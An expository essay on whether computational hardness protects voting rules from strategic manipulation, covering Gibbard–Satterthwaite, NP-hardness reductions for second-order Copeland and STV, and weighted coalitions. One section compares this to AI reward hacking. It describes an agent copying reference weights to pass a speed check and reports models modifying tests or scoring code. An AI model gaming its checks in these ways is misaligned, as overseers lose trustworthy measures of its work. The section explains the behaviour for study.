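# Computational hardness as protection against strategic voters and strong optimizers

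## Manipulable voting rules, exploitable rewards and hard problems

The idea that computational hardness can protect against manipulation comes from voting theory. Voters can sometimes get a better result by misreporting what they want, and no reasonable way of counting ranked ballots prevents this completely. In 1989 the operations researchers John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed that an election might still be safe if voters can't do enough computation to work out which false vote would help them. AI developers may be relying on something similar. They train a system on a score that only roughly tracks what they want, and they hope that training never finds behaviours that raise the score without doing the job.

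A *voting rule* (economists also say "social choice function") is a function that takes every voter's ranking of the candidates and returns a winner. A *profile* is the full list of rankings in one election, one for each voter. A *manipulation* is a false ranking that produces a winner the voter truly prefers to the one an honest ranking would produce. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, use the word as a technical term for strategic misreporting, without implying wrongdoing.

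### A worked election

In *AI's War on Manipulation*, Faliszewski and Procaccia describe Bitotia, an imaginary country that has to choose how its computers will write numbers. The candidates are little-endian (L), big-endian (B) and unary (U). Bitotia uses the Borda count, which with three candidates gives 2 points to each ballot's first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its last. Of the 209 voters, 104 truly rank L > B > U, 98 rank B > L > U, and 7 rank U > B > L.

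If everyone votes honestly, L gets 2 × 104 + 98 = 306 points, B gets 2 × 98 + 104 + 7 = 307, and U gets 14. B wins by one point, and each L supporter gave B a point by ranking it second. An L supporter who notices this can vote L > U > B instead. This false ballot leaves L's total unchanged and takes a point from B. Voting theorists call this "burying" the rival.

| Ballots cast | L | B | U | Result |
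|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | 306 | 307 | 14 | B wins |
| One L supporter buries B | 306 | 306 | 15 | L and B tie |
| Two L supporters bury B | 306 | 305 | 16 | L wins |
| All L supporters bury B | 306 | 203 | 118 | L wins |
| All supporters of L and B bury their rival | 208 | 203 | 216 | U wins |

The second row shows a tie, but a voting rule must return one winner. If Bitotia breaks ties in favour of L, one false ballot is enough, which is a manipulation as defined above. If ties go to B, it takes two L supporters acting together. This is a *coalitional manipulation*, in which several voters coordinate their ballots.

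In the last row, U wins even though 202 of the 209 voters like it least. With all 104 L supporters burying B, U overtakes L only once 95 of the 98 B supporters bury L. Still, each of those voters is doing something that looks sensible in isolation, which is one reason to worry about manipulation. Conitzer and Walsh list others. A well-liked candidate can lose simply because everyone expects it to lose and nobody wants to waste a vote, and the ballots then don't show how popular it was. Voters who know less cast less effective votes. People also spend effort on outguessing each other that they could have spent on something useful.

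Finding the lie in Bitotia takes almost no thought (in the story, a voter thinks of it while falling asleep). But the lie works only because the profile happens to be close. If B had led L by two points or more, no single L supporter could have changed the result, because each can take at most one point off B.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Every voting rule that most people would accept shares this flaw with the Borda count. Gibbard (1973) proved this in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975. The theorem covers voting rules that choose a single winner for every profile, without using chance, and that let voters hold any ranking of the candidates. Suppose such a rule has at least three possible winners, meaning candidates who each win under some profile, and is not a dictatorship, where one voter's favourite among the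 possible winners always wins. Then there is at least one profile at which some voter can gain by misreporting. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can ever gain this way, so the theorem shows that among these rules, when there are three or more possible winners, only dictatorships are strategy-proof.

If any one of these conditions is dropped, some voting rules are strategy-proof. Majority voting between two candidates is one example. Electing the median voter's favourite is also strategy-proof if the number of voters is odd and they all judge candidates by their position on a single line, such as from low tax to high tax. When two candidates are on the same side of a voter's favourite, the voter must prefer the one closer to that favourite. But as Conitzer and Walsh point out, nobody can make voters' preferences fit on a line when they don't. Randomness helps a little, because drawing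 one ballot at random and electing its first choice gives no one a reason to lie, but this rule ignores all the other ballots.

For two voters, the proof runs roughly as follows. Suppose a rule is strategy-proof, and call the candidates that voter 2 can still elect once voter 1's ballot is fixed voter 2's menu. Voter 2's honest ballot must elect their favourite candidate on the menu, since otherwise a different ballot would serve them better. Now suppose that voter 1's favourite is x, and that the menu contains x and y but not z, who is also a possible winner under the rule. Let voter 1 truly rank x > z > y, and voter 2 z > y > x. Then y wins, because y is voter 2's favourite on the menu. But voter 1 prefers z to y, and can get z elected by pretending to rank it first, because a strategy-proof rule must elect a possible winner whom both voters rank first. Voter 1 therefore gains by lying,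 which contradicts the assumption that the rule is strategy-proof. This argument also relies on voter 2's menu depending only on voter 1's first choice, which requires a separate proof. The menu must therefore contain either only voter 1's favourite, which makes voter 1 a dictator, or every possible winner, which makes voter 2 a dictator. A last step shows that the rule can't switch between these two kinds of menu depending on voter 1's ballot.

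The theorem establishes that every rule other than a dictatorship has at least one profile where some voter can gain by voting falsely. With three candidates and 209 voters there are 6²⁰⁹ possible profiles, a number with 163 digits, and the theorem guarantees that one of them is manipulable. It doesn't establish how many more there are, whether real electorates ever produce them, or how a voter in one would find a false ballot that helps. The hope behind using computational hardness as protection is that finding such a ballot will be too difficult.

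### What makes a problem hard

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the work grows with the size of the input. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. This is the usual formal criterion for "fast". Trying all subsets of n things takes 2ⁿ steps. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which would take a machine doing a billion steps a second some 40 trillion years.

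For many problems, finding a solution seems to require that kind of search, even though checking one is fast. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, give the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which is painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check. In the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, given the site's whole friendship graph. Anyone can verify a proposed group by looking up each pair, but nobody knows a significantly faster way to find one than trying all the groups.

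*NP* is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and it usually includes manipulation. Conitzer and Walsh frame manipulation as the question of whether, given everyone else's ballots, the remaining voter can cast a ballot that makes a chosen candidate win. With 20 candidates there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible ballots, too many to try one by one. But checking any one ballot only requires counting the votes once, which is fast under most voting rules.

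A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that any instance of any NP problem can be translated quickly into an instance of it. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would therefore yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is *NP-complete*. Fortnow's friendship problem is NP-complete in its general form, and so are tens of thousands of others, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none do. Nobody has found an algorithm that solves any of them quickly on all inputs. Whether one could exist is the P versus NP question, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The question was still open in December 2026, but most computer scientists expect that P and NP differ.

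Proving whether P equals NP would not by itself settle whether computational hardness protects elections in practice. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use. It is also possible that P ≠ NP and that practical solvers still "work just fine on the problems we actually care about".

### Worst case and average case

NP-hardness is a form of *worst-case hardness*, which means that every fast algorithm fails on some inputs (assuming P ≠ NP), though these may be rare. *Average-case hardness* is a much stronger property. It means that every fast algorithm fails on a substantial share of the inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) explain in *Average-Case Complexity* that every efficient algorithm makes infinitely many mistakes over all inputs if a problem is intractable in the worst case, and errs on a set of inputs that has noticeably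 large probability if the problem is intractable on average.

The standard illustration is PARTITION, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. Mertens (2003), in *The Easiest Hard Problem*, works through the list 8, 7, 6, 5, 4. An obvious method is to take the numbers from largest to smallest and add each to the group with the smaller sum. This ends with 8 + 5 + 4 = 17 against 7 + 6 = 13, and misses the even split, 8 + 7 = 6 + 5 + 4. PARTITION is NP-complete, so presumably no fast method gets every list right.

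But most lists are easy. If the numbers are small, one can go through the list and record every sum that some group can reach. For 100 numbers below 1,000, that record never has more than about 100,000 entries, whereas there are 2¹⁰⁰ groups. (This is consistent with NP-hardness, because the difficult lists contain numbers so long that the record becomes astronomically large.) Long lists also tend to be easy because they have so many solutions. Mertens ran two search algorithms on lists of random numbers with 20 binary digits. The work grew exponentially up to a little over 20 numbers, then began to fall. With more than 80 numbers, the better algorithm found an even split on its first attempt. By Mertens's formula, a typical list of 80 such numbers can be divided evenly in around 2⁵⁷ ways.

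Whether PARTITION is easy on average depends on the distribution of inputs. When the numbers are random and have more digits than the list has entries, even splits almost never exist, and finding the most nearly even one appears to be hard. In *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025) proved that no fast algorithm gets much closer to an even split of random high-precision numbers than the best known method does, provided that certain standard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. The same problem can therefore be trivial for one source of inputs and intractable for another, and knowing that it is NP-hard isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

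Anyone who wants to use hardness as protection needs average-case hardness. Cryptographers have long known this, since a cipher that resists attack for only one key in a billion is useless. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo (1995) states the requirement as the ability to generate instances that are almost all hard. He also describes a hypothetical world, "Heuristica", in which NP problems are intractable in the worst case but tractable on average for every efficiently samplable distribution, and even finding a hard instance is intractable. Nobody had ruled out that world when Bogdanov and Trevisan wrote their survey, which calls it a major open question whether P ≠ NP implies that some NP problem is hard on average. Election designers face a further difficulty because voters supply the profile, whereas cryptographers choose the distribution of keys, and Impagliazzo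 observes that the distributions that arise in practice are often difficult to characterise.

### Proxy rewards and reward exploits

In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, the system acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to favour behaviour that scores highly. Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they use a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for it. A *reward exploit* is behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward but fails at what the designers wanted, and *reward hacking* is finding and using one. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) has a slightly stricter definition, under which the behaviour must both raise the proxy reward and lower the "true reward", the hypothetical score that the designers would be happy to see a system optimize.

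One example is a task that BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, adopted from the AI evaluation group METR. An AI agent receives a script that trains a language model and has to make the script run faster. The score depends on how many seconds the script takes, and a submission counts only if the resulting model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are close enough to those of a reference model. The designers want faster training, but an agent can skip the training and copy the reference weights into place, which takes hardly any time and passes the check.

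Such exploits do occur. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that tried, often successfully, to raise their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) found that language models pursue the visible score at the expense of hidden safety goals even without training on the task.

A voting rule turns ballots into a winner, and a proxy reward turns behaviour into a score. In both cases the designer has in effect published a function that someone else can search for inputs that give a better result. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also has a counterpart for rewards, a result by Skalse and colleagues that *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites, on how rarely a proxy reward is free of exploits. But even if exploits are guaranteed to exist, a voter or a learning system may not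 find one. A designer who cannot remove them might settle for their being too hard to find, which raises the question of whether anyone can rely on that difficulty.

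## The proposal to protect elections by making manipulation hard to compute

Most familiar voting rules have no computational protection against manipulation. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proved this in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* with a short, fast algorithm that finds a ballot electing a chosen candidate whenever one exists. They then described a rule on which that algorithm fails, and proved that no fast algorithm works for that rule unless P = NP.

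Both results concern a single voter, the manipulator, who knows every other ballot and wants to make a chosen candidate win. Conitzer and Walsh point out that a voter who can work out whether this is possible for one candidate can check every candidate and so find the best winner they can bring about. Nobody in a large election knows every other ballot, but Endriss explains in his lecture slides *Computational Social Choice* (2009) that the assumption is deliberately unrealistic. It makes manipulation as easy as possible, so a proof that manipulation is still intractable is a stronger result.

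### The greedy algorithm

The algorithm builds the manipulator's ballot from the top down. It puts the favoured candidate, c, in first place, then fills each lower place with any remaining candidate who can go there without overtaking c. If no remaining candidate can, it stops and reports that no ballot elects c. Computer scientists call such a method *greedy* because it settles each place without looking ahead and never goes back.

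In Bitotia's election between little-endian (L), big-endian (B) and unary (U), a single L supporter could use the algorithm as follows. The other 208 ballots give L 304 points, B 306 and U 14. Putting L first brings L to 306. Second place is worth one point, which would put B ahead of L at 307 but bring U only to 15, so the supporter puts U second and B last. B stays at 306, tied with L. The algorithm returns L > U > B, the burying ballot, and L wins if ties go to L. If ties go to B, B wins even when ranked last, and the algorithm correctly reports that one L supporter can't make L win alone.

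A voter can choose among six ballots without an algorithm. With 20 candidates, there are too many possible ballots to try them all, but the greedy algorithm needs at most 190 checks (19 for second place, 18 for third, and so on).

Bartholdi and colleagues proved that it works for every voting rule that meets two conditions. Write S(P, i) for the score of candidate i when the manipulator casts ballot P and the other ballots stay the same. The rule must be *responsive*, meaning that a candidate with the highest score wins. It must also be *monotone*: if every candidate below i on ballot P′ is also below i on ballot P, then S(P′, i) ≤ S(P, i).

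Two ballots with the same candidates below i must therefore give i the same score, whatever order those candidates are in, because neither score can be lower than the other. This lets the algorithm check each place as it goes. When it tries a candidate in the next place, all the other unplaced candidates will go below, so it can compute that candidate's score before ordering them. The score of c is fixed from the start because c is at the top of the ballot. So if the algorithm fills the whole ballot, no candidate scores higher than c.

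It remains to prove that the algorithm never gives up too early. Suppose that it stops with a group R of candidates still to place, even though some other ballot, P′, would elect c. Let r be the member of R that P′ ranks highest. On P′, r stands above all the rest of R and possibly above other candidates too. Now let G be the greedy ballot with r in the next free place. On G, r stands above the rest of R and nobody else. This gives a chain of inequalities:

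S(G, r) ≤ S(P′, r) ≤ S(P′, c) ≤ S(G, c)

The first step holds because every candidate below r on G is also below r on P′. The middle step holds because c wins under P′, and the last because c is at the top of G. So the algorithm could have placed r next without r overtaking c, and it would not have stopped.

Many well-known rules meet both conditions:

| Voting rule | A candidate's score | What the manipulator's ballot contributes |
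|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Number of first places | One vote, if the candidate is above everyone else |
| Borda | Points for position, summed over ballots | One point for each candidate below |
| Maximin | Votes received in the candidate's worst head-to-head contest | One vote in each contest against a candidate below |
| Copeland | Head-to-head wins minus head-to-head losses | One vote in each contest against a candidate below |

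A head-to-head contest compares two candidates by counting how many voters rank each above the other. In all four rules, the manipulator's ballot affects a candidate's score only through which candidates are ranked below that candidate. Making the formula more complicated doesn't make manipulation hard either. Bartholdi and colleagues mention a score made of one third of the Borda count, one fifth of the Copeland score and two sevenths of the maximin score, and the greedy algorithm works on that too. These results apply to a single manipulator, and some of these rules can be hard for a coalition to manipulate.

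### Second-order Copeland

A voting rule is of no use if it is hard to manipulate only because nobody can work out who won. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed such a rule. Bartholdi remarks on his Georgia Tech research page, *Voting and social choice*, that a candidate's term might expire before anyone could establish that the candidate had won. He and his colleagues therefore looked for a rule that is "easy to use but hard to abuse", meaning that votes can be counted quickly but manipulations take a long time to find.

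They found one in chess. Copeland scores often tie, and *second-order Copeland* breaks ties by adding up the Copeland scores of the opponents each tied candidate defeated. The candidate with the highest total wins. The international and US chess federations used this tie-break or close variants of it in tournaments.

Second-order scores are not monotone. Suppose that candidate a beats x but not y, and that x and y are tied before the manipulator votes. The ballots a > x > y and a > y > x have the same candidates below a. But with the first ballot x beats y, which raises x's Copeland score and therefore a's second-order score. With the second ballot y beats x instead, and a gains nothing. Because the order of the lower candidates now matters, the greedy algorithm can no longer fill each place on the ballot before considering the next. Even putting the favoured candidate first can backfire,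 because if this wins the candidate another contest, it also raises the second-order score of every rival who beat that candidate.

This shows only that one algorithm fails, and another fast algorithm might still succeed. To rule that out (assuming P ≠ NP), Bartholdi and colleagues used a *reduction*. They showed how to translate every instance of a known NP-hard problem into an election, so that anyone who could quickly find the right ballot could also quickly solve the original problem.

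### Turning a logic problem into a tournament

The original problem is a form of *satisfiability*. It has variables that can each be true or false. A *literal* is a variable or its negation. A *clause* is a list of literals joined by "or", so it is true if at least one of them is true. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. In the version called 3,4-SAT, which Tovey proved NP-complete in 1984, each clause contains three different variables and each variable appears in exactly four clauses.

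Bartholdi and colleagues first turned the formula into an unfinished round-robin tournament. It has a favoured candidate, c, one candidate for each clause, and two literal candidates for each variable, one standing for the variable and one for its negation. The only undecided contests are those between the two literal candidates for the same variable. Each clause candidate has beaten the three literal candidates that appear in its clause and lost to all the other literal candidates.

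The rest of the tournament is padding, with 30 filler candidates for every clause and one extra candidate to balance the scores. The padding ensures four things, however the open contests turn out:

- c and all the clause candidates tie for first place on ordinary Copeland score.
- c's second-order score doesn't change.
- Each clause candidate starts exactly 3 second-order points behind c.
- Nobody else can catch c.

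The proof scores candidates by wins instead of wins minus losses, which gives the same ranking because every candidate is in the same number of contests. Under this scoring, a clause candidate gains one second-order point each time a literal candidate it has beaten wins an open contest.

The last step is to read the results as truth values. A literal that *loses* its open contest counts as true, and one that wins counts as false. A variable and its negation can't both win, so every set of results corresponds to exactly one assignment. Under this convention, each clause candidate gains a point for every false literal in its clause.

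If X and Y are true and Z is false, the clause "X or not-Y or Z" has two false literals, not-Y and Z. Those literals win their contests, so the clause candidate gains 2 points and finishes 1 behind c. If X is false too, the clause candidate gains all 3 points and ties c. A clause candidate can tie c only if all three of its literals are false, which is exactly when the clause fails. So c wins outright if and only if every clause holds, and finding results that make c win outright means finding an assignment that satisfies the formula.

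No candidate has more than one open contest, so the open contests could all belong to the final round of a chess tournament. Bartholdi and colleagues note that if the tournament comes down to tie-breaks, a team may therefore find it hard to play strategically even with only one round left.

### Turning the tournament into votes

The next step is to find a profile of ballots that gives exactly these results, with the open contests as ties. For an odd number n of candidates, the construction begins with a profile in which every contest is a tie. By a standard theorem about graphs, the candidates can be arranged in (n − 1)/2 loops, each passing through every candidate once, so that any two candidates are neighbours on exactly one loop. Cutting a loop at any one of its n links gives a ballot, so each loop gives n ballots. Adding the reverse of each ballot makes 2n per loop, or n(n − 1) in total.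 Every contest is tied because each ballot is paired with its reverse.

Now suppose that a should beat b. The two are neighbours on some loop, so one of the ballots ends with b second to last and a last. Swapping them gives a one more vote and b one fewer, and a wins by exactly two votes. No other contest changes, because nobody stood between them. Doing this for every decided contest reproduces the tournament. (If the number of candidates is even, one adds a dummy candidate and deletes it at the end.)

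The manipulator then adds one ballot, which breaks every tie but can't reverse any contest with a margin of two votes. Each literal candidate is in only one tied contest, so the manipulator can settle these contests independently by ranking each variable above or below its negation. With v variables there are 2ᵛ ways to do this, one for each assignment. Deciding whether some ballot elects c is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether the formula has a solution.

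A manipulation also has to give the manipulator a better result than an honest vote would. To ensure this, Bartholdi and colleagues break ties in favour of the clause candidates and have the manipulator truly rank c first, then one clause candidate, C₁, and then the three literal candidates that C₁ has beaten. If the manipulator votes honestly, those three win their tied contests, C₁ ties with c, and the tie-break elects C₁. The manipulator prefers only c to C₁, so a manipulation exists if and only if the formula has a solution.

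Second-order Copeland with a fixed order for breaking ties returns a single winner and isn't a dictatorship, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to it, and some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. The rule also treats all voters alike and elects any candidate who beats every other one head to head. Counting the votes is fast, but deciding whether a given voter can gain by misreporting is NP-complete.

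The elections in the proof are very unlike real ones. Under the paper's construction, a formula with 30 variables and 40 clauses would produce an election with 1,302 candidates and about 1.7 million voters. A computer can easily check all 2³⁰ (about a billion) assignments for a formula of that size. Exponential growth makes this search impractical only for larger formulas, which need even larger elections. The proof is still valid because it needs only some family of elections to be hard, but it doesn't show whether smaller or more ordinary elections are hard too.

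### Single transferable vote

Hardly anyone outside chess uses second-order Copeland. Two years later, Bartholdi and James Orlin proved a similar result for the *single transferable vote* (STV), which has a long political history. In its single-winner form, the count repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places and passes each of that candidate's ballots to the next remaining candidate on it. Walsh (2009) notes in *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* that Ireland elects its president this way and Australia its House of Representatives. Bartholdi and Orlin proved that determining whether any ballot would elect a favoured candidate is NP-complete for a single voter who knows every other ballot.

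*Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (Menton and Singh, 2011) restates the reduction, which starts from a different NP-complete problem, *exact cover*. Given 3k items and n sets that each contain three of them, the problem is to decide whether one can choose k of the sets that together contain every item exactly once.

In the corresponding election, the favoured candidate c starts one vote ahead of a rival, w. All the voters who don't put c first rank w just above c, so c can't gain any votes until w drops out. Each item also has a candidate, who starts one vote behind w. If an item candidate drops out, its votes go to w, and c can no longer win. The manipulator therefore has to get every item candidate ahead of w before any of them would drop out.

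Each set has two candidates, *yes* and *no*, and exactly one of them drops out early. If *yes* drops out, each of the set's three item candidates receives two extra votes, enough to lift it above w. If *no* drops out, the two votes go instead to one additional candidate, who must also stay ahead of w and needs the votes from at least n − k sets to do so. So *yes* can drop out for at most k sets, and those k sets must lift all 3k items above w, which is possible only if no two of them overlap. When they form an exact cover, w has the fewest votes, drops out, and passes many votes to c, who wins.

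The manipulator controls whether *yes* or *no* drops out. Each set has another pair of candidates who start tied near the bottom, and the manipulator's single vote keeps one of them in the race slightly longer than the other. The first to drop out releases votes that decide between *yes* and *no*. The second drops out soon afterwards, and the manipulator's ballot passes to the pair belonging to the next set. One ballot therefore breaks n ties in succession, giving 2ⁿ possible sequences. The manipulator must make all these choices in advance and learns whether they were right only when the count reaches the items.

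Bartholdi and Orlin stressed that this resistance holds even when voters know one another's preferences. They made a similar argument about a well-known defect of STV, in which ranking a candidate higher can make that candidate lose. They proved that recognising when this happens is NP-complete, and suggested that the defect might be less of a threat than it seems because this makes it hard to exploit.

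Elimination seems to be much of the reason STV is hard to manipulate. STV is plurality voting with the weakest candidate removed in each round, and plurality on its own is trivial to manipulate. Davies, Narodytska and Walsh (2012), in *Eliminating the Weakest Link*, observe that most of the few rules then known to be NP-hard for one ordinary voter to manipulate also remove candidates in rounds. Two of them are elimination versions of the Borda count. Davies and colleagues proved the same hardness for a rule that repeatedly removes the candidate with the most last places. But elimination doesn't guarantee hardness, since they also constructed an artificial rule that is NP-hard to manipulate and becomes easy once elimination rounds are added. Elimination rounds also introduce STV's defect. Moving the winner up a ballot can make the winner lose under the elimination versions of the Borda count,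 but not under the plain version.

### From hardness to honest voting

That a rule is NP-hard to manipulate is a fact about the rule. Whether an election is safe depends on what its voters do, and getting from one to the other takes several steps. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. In some elections, a voter has a manipulation available.
2. Finding the manipulation is NP-hard.
3. Voters can't solve NP-hard problems.
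4. A voter who finds no manipulation votes honestly.

If all of this holds, people vote honestly under a rule they could in principle exploit. Bartholdi and colleagues more tentatively write that their rule "might not be manipulable in practice". In *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang likewise aim to make manipulations so hard to find that voters are unlikely to find them.

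The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem establishes the first premise. The two reductions establish the second for second-order Copeland and STV, but only for certain profiles, which may not be the ones real voters face.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that voters can't solve NP-hard problems. Even if P ≠ NP, a voter has to solve only one instance, which may well be easy. Bartholdi and colleagues say practical experience confirms that NP-hard problems are difficult, but that experience is mixed. For example, most of Mertens's lists of numbers were easy to solve.

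Conitzer and colleagues argue that manipulation becomes a more serious concern when software votes on people's behalf. An expert can write a strategic voting program once and distribute it to any number of users, including unsophisticated ones. Programs also have more computing power than people, and they often vote in anonymous settings where nobody would disapprove of an insincere ballot.

The final premise is about behaviour, so no theorem about computation can establish it. Hardness can prevent a voter from knowing which lie will work, but some voters may lie anyway. An L supporter in Bitotia, for example, can bury B on a hunch. That ballot is dishonest even if it does not change the result.

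### The replies to five concerns

Bartholdi and colleagues compared their aim with cryptography, where encrypting a message and reading it with the key should be easy, but reading it without the key should be hard. They wrote that a voting rule, like a cipher, should ideally be "dependably hard to abuse", and acknowledged that they had proved only that theirs is hard to manipulate in the worst case. They wanted essentially average-case hardness, which they thought complexity theory could not establish at the time.

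They ended their paper by replying to five concerns that readers might have. One is that complexity doesn't matter, since no manipulator ever has complete information about how others will vote. They answered that anyone trying to protect an election should make the most conservative assumptions. This reply is sound for results showing that manipulation is hard. But the result for rules that the greedy algorithm defeats depends more on complete information, and a voter who lacks it may not be able to use the algorithm at all.

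Another concern is that Bartholdi and colleagues had missed the point of the impossibility theorems. On this view, the theorems matter because they show that voters have an incentive to misreport, so researchers must study voting as a game. Bartholdi and colleagues agreed that game theory is important here, but thought their result weakened this particular reason for it. Their reply works only if the incentive disappears when a voter can't find a false ballot that would help, which again assumes that a voter who finds nothing votes honestly.

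The remaining three concerns are about how common the hard cases are, and they conceded all three. One is that very few of all possible elections may be manipulable. They replied that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't establish how many are, either. Their own theorem shows that some manipulable elections are hard to manipulate, but not how many, so it is "weak exactly where" Gibbard–Satterthwaite is weak. This is a fair comparison of the mathematics, but it is less reassuring to someone running an election, because the two theorems could be about different profiles, and every manipulable profile that comes up in practice might be easy to manipulate.

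Bartholdi and colleagues also left it to experiments to determine whether real elections are dependably easy to manipulate. Elections might be too small for exponential growth to matter. With five candidates there are only 120 possible ballots, and a manipulator can try them all. Or people's preferences might have some structure that makes manipulations easy to spot.

Finally, someone might find a heuristic, a method that works well on most elections but isn't guaranteed to work on all of them. They accepted that good heuristics would weaken the practical value of their idea, and said that finding some would be very interesting. Walsh later reported that in almost every STV election he tested, a computer could quickly find a way for a single voter to manipulate the result or prove that there was none.

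## How hardness depends on candidates, weights and coalitions

The hardness proofs for second-order Copeland and STV need the number of candidates to grow without limit. With m candidates, a voter has m! possible ballots (m × (m − 1) × … × 1), which is 6 for three candidates, 120 for five and about 3.6 million for ten. A computer that can count the election a thousand times a second could try all 3.6 million in about an hour. So if the ballots are easy to count and there are only a few candidates, one voter who knows the other ballots can find any manipulation that exists by trying every possible ballot.

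Under STV the voter can do much better than that. Conitzer and colleagues describe an algorithm that follows the count round by round and branches only where the manipulator's vote could save the candidate who is about to drop out. A manipulator who saves that candidate has committed their vote until the candidate does drop out, so they have no choice to make in the next round. The work for m candidates is therefore roughly the work for m − 1 plus the work for m − 2, which means it grows like the Fibonacci numbers, by a factor of about 1.62 with each added candidate. That factor compounds to about 123 for ten candidates and about 15,000 for twenty, a tiny fraction of the number of possible ballots. The growth is still exponential, but it is a real obstacle only with far more candidates than most elections have.

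A coalition has more combinations of ballots to consider than a single voter. If all votes count equally, though, all that matters is how many members cast each ballot. With three candidates, a coalition of 100 has about 97 million distinct ways to vote. Conitzer and colleagues point out that n manipulators never have more than (n + 1)^(m!) options, where m is the number of candidates. When m is fixed, this bound is a fixed power of n, so the problem is formally easy. An exhaustive search can still be hopeless in practice, because with five candidates the exponent is 120, and ten manipulators already have some 250 trillion combinations.

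### Weighted votes

Conitzer and colleagues showed that manipulation can be computationally hard even with only three or four candidates if voters have different weights, where a vote of weight k counts as k identical ballots. Shareholders vote this way, and Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2005), in *Dichotomy for Voting Systems*, add the example of New York State, where every county outside New York City once used weighted votes in its government. With unequal weights, it matters who casts which ballot, so 50 manipulators who each choose between two sensible ballots have 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, however few candidates there are.

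Choosing among those combinations can amount to solving PARTITION, the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. In *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*, Conitzer and Sandholm show how to turn any such list into a Borda election with three candidates, a, b and p, in which the coalition wants p to win.

The list 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 from earlier sums to 30. Each number becomes a manipulator whose weight is six times as large, so the weights are 48, 42, 36, 30 and 24. There are also two honest voters of weight 89 each. One ranks a > b > p and the other ranks b > a > p, which gives a and b 267 points each and p none. All the manipulators should rank p first, which gives p 360 points. Each manipulator then only has to choose whether to rank a or b second.

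If the manipulators split as 8 + 5 + 4 against 7 + 6, the rival backed by the heavier group gets 102 more points and beats p by 369 to 360. If they split as 8 + 7 against 6 + 5 + 4, each rival gets 90 more points and finishes on 357, so p wins. No uneven split works, because the weights are multiples of six and a rival with more than 90 extra points must have at least 96. The coalition can therefore elect p exactly when the list has an even split, so a fast algorithm for finding the coalition's ballots would also solve PARTITION quickly.

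This proof shows hardness only when the weights are large, because PARTITION is easy when the numbers are small. Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra noticed that some earlier proofs did not account for this and used many separate honest voters where the argument needs one voter with a large weight. Listing the voters separately makes the election exponentially longer than the list of numbers, so an algorithm that takes exponential time on the list may count as fast. Hardness with three candidates therefore needs weights with many digits. If the US states voted in a three-candidate Borda election with their electoral votes as weights, a coalition could record every total that some group of its members can reach, which is at most 539 totals because there are 538 electoral votes.

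Conitzer and colleagues found the exact number of candidates at which weighted manipulation becomes NP-complete for each of several voting rules. They also studied *destructive* manipulation, where the coalition only wants to stop a particular candidate from winning.

| Voting rule | Making a chosen candidate win | Stopping a chosen candidate |
|---|---|---|
| STV, plurality with runoff | NP-complete from 3 candidates | NP-complete from 3 candidates |
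| Borda, veto | NP-complete from 3 candidates | Easy |
| Copeland, maximin | NP-complete from 4 candidates | Easy |
| Plurality, knockout cup | Easy | Easy |

Plurality with runoff holds a second round between the two leading candidates. Under veto, each voter names one candidate to reject, and the candidate with the fewest rejections wins. A knockout cup is a bracket of head-to-head contests, and it is computationally easy to manipulate if voters know the bracket. If officials instead draw the bracket at random after the vote, deciding whether manipulators can raise their preferred candidate's chance of winning above a given level becomes NP-complete at seven candidates.

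Copeland and maximin are easy to manipulate with three candidates because any coalition that can succeed can do so with all its members casting the same ballot, so it has only six ballots to test. Destructive manipulation is easy under four of these rules for a similar reason. For each rival, the coalition tests whether it succeeds when all its members rank that rival first and the unwanted candidate last. If it fails for every rival, no other set of ballots will work. This is a serious gap in the protection because keeping a candidate out is a common reason to vote strategically.

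### Diversity of dislike

Plurality, veto and Borda are *scoring rules*, which give each candidate a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot. One can write such a rule as a list of points from first place to last, α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ … ≥ αₘ. Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra proved that weighted manipulation is NP-complete if α₂ to αₘ are not all equal, and easy otherwise. They call this condition "diversity of dislike" because it requires a ballot to distinguish among the candidates who aren't the voter's favourite.

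- Plurality has the list 1, 0, …, 0. All the values after the first are equal, so it is easy to manipulate.
- Veto has the list 1, …, 1, 0. With three or more candidates, the values after the first include both 1 and 0, so it is hard.
- Borda has the list m − 1, m − 2, …, 0, which is also hard with three or more candidates.

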